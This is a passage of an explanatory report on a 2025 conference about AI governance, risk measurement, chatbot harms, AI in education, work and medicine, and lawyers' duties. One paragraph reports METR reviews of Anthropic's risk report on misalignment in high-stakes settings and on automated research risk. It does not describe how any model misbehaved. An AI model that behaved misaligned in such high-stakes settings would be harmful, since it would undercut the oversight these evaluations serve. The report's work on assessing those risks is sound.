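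Asked whether money might lead the AI industry into unethical behaviour, Crampton answered that "good governance is actually just good business". She added that industry shouldn't govern alone, and that universities, governments and civil society all had important roles. Her business argument works best when a failure hurts the customer. A hospital will drop a supplier whose software invents symptoms, but the victim of a deepfake was never a customer of the company that made the tool, so they can't take their business elsewhere. The groups Crampton named would have to protect these victims.

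Rules that tighten as risk rises also require someone to measure the risk. On the first day, Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the measurement challenges in enforcing AI risk frameworks important and hoped for "much more mature analysis" within a year. That hope now looks optimistic. Nineteen months later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their own review for METR "relatively lightweight", and they had only the AI company Anthropic's internal report to work from. METR had much more of the company's data for a November review of the risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

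### Harms already present

Hoda Heidari opened the 2025 conference with a list of headlines about harm. The top one was about a man who had died by suicide after forming a bond with an AI chatbot. Kolter told Robinsonjohnson that emotional bonds with chatbots were the immediate harm that worried him most, "because we don't know the effect".

One death can't show how often such bonds do harm, or what the chatbot contributed. Kolter was concerned that nobody knew. That fits poorly with his position on the panel, where he had refused to accept that a lack of verification made the systems unready. Perhaps he thought the gains from AI in general, unlike those from artificial companionship, justified some uncertainty, but he isn't on record as saying so.

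Marsha Lovett was studying whether generative AI improves education. When the moderator, Jodi Forlizzi, asked how to use AI in training new employees, Lovett said that people may do a task better with an AI tool, but whether they have learned more is "a totally different question". One way to find out is to test them again without the tool. This matters to employers because a trainee who produces good reports with AI may not be able to spot a bad one.

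Lovett said that concern about AI in classrooms had shifted to whether relying too much on it could weaken people's thinking more broadly. A doctoral student working with her fellow panellist Sarah Fox had reported such an effect in research done with Microsoft, according to Robinsonjohnson. Crampton, who was from Microsoft, hadn't heard of the paper.

Fox argued that developers should put workers at the centre of AI design. Hotel and transport workers know things about their jobs that a developer may miss, so involving them could make the tools better as well as fairer. But employers usually choose and pay for the software. If it is meant to cut staff, consulting workers about its design won't protect their jobs unless they can also refuse the software.

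Smith expected AI to destroy some jobs but create more, because people would have to watch the systems and step in when they went wrong. She had been a photojournalist, trained in the darkroom, and came to prefer Photoshop, partly because it didn't expose her to chemicals. Kolter thought future jobs might not look like real work to people today, just as many current jobs wouldn't look like real work to someone from the Middle Ages. He said people would still have goals and society would be richer.

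Kolter's forecast exposes a weakness in Smith's comparison. Photoshop changed how photographers worked, but it couldn't do the rest of their work. A system that could do any colleague's job could probably do much of the supervising too. Even before such a system exists, one person might supervise software that had replaced several others.

Shiv Rao argued for AI by describing his father, also a doctor, who had retired because he couldn't type fast enough. Rao's company, Abridge, makes software that drafts medical notes from conversations with patients, and he said his father would still be practising if he had had something like it. The software is a good example of what Horvitz meant by supporting human work. But a mistake in a note can affect later treatment, and a tired doctor may approve a draft without reading it closely. Rao accepted that medicine needed more checks than designing a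 poster, and expected "the right kind of friction".

### What lawyers owe their clients

Carolyn Austin of K&L Gates argued that all of lawyers' existing legal and ethical responsibilities still apply when they use generative AI. Attendees heard that almost half of lawyers were using AI, and Austin said that technical literacy had become essential to getting hired.

The duty of confidentiality limits what a lawyer can type into a chatbot, since the company that runs it may end up with a client's document. Partners must supervise the people who report to them, including how they use AI, so a partner is still responsible for a bad contract that a junior colleague produced with software. Lawyers also have to communicate clearly with clients.

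Austin emphasized competence, which she said explicitly includes understanding what technology can and can't do, and keeping that knowledge up to date. "We can't opt out," she said. She concluded that firms need internal AI policies and regular training. The duty she described, to understand AI, is narrower than Horvitz's duty to apply it, because a lawyer who knows the technology well could still decide that a client's case is better off without it.
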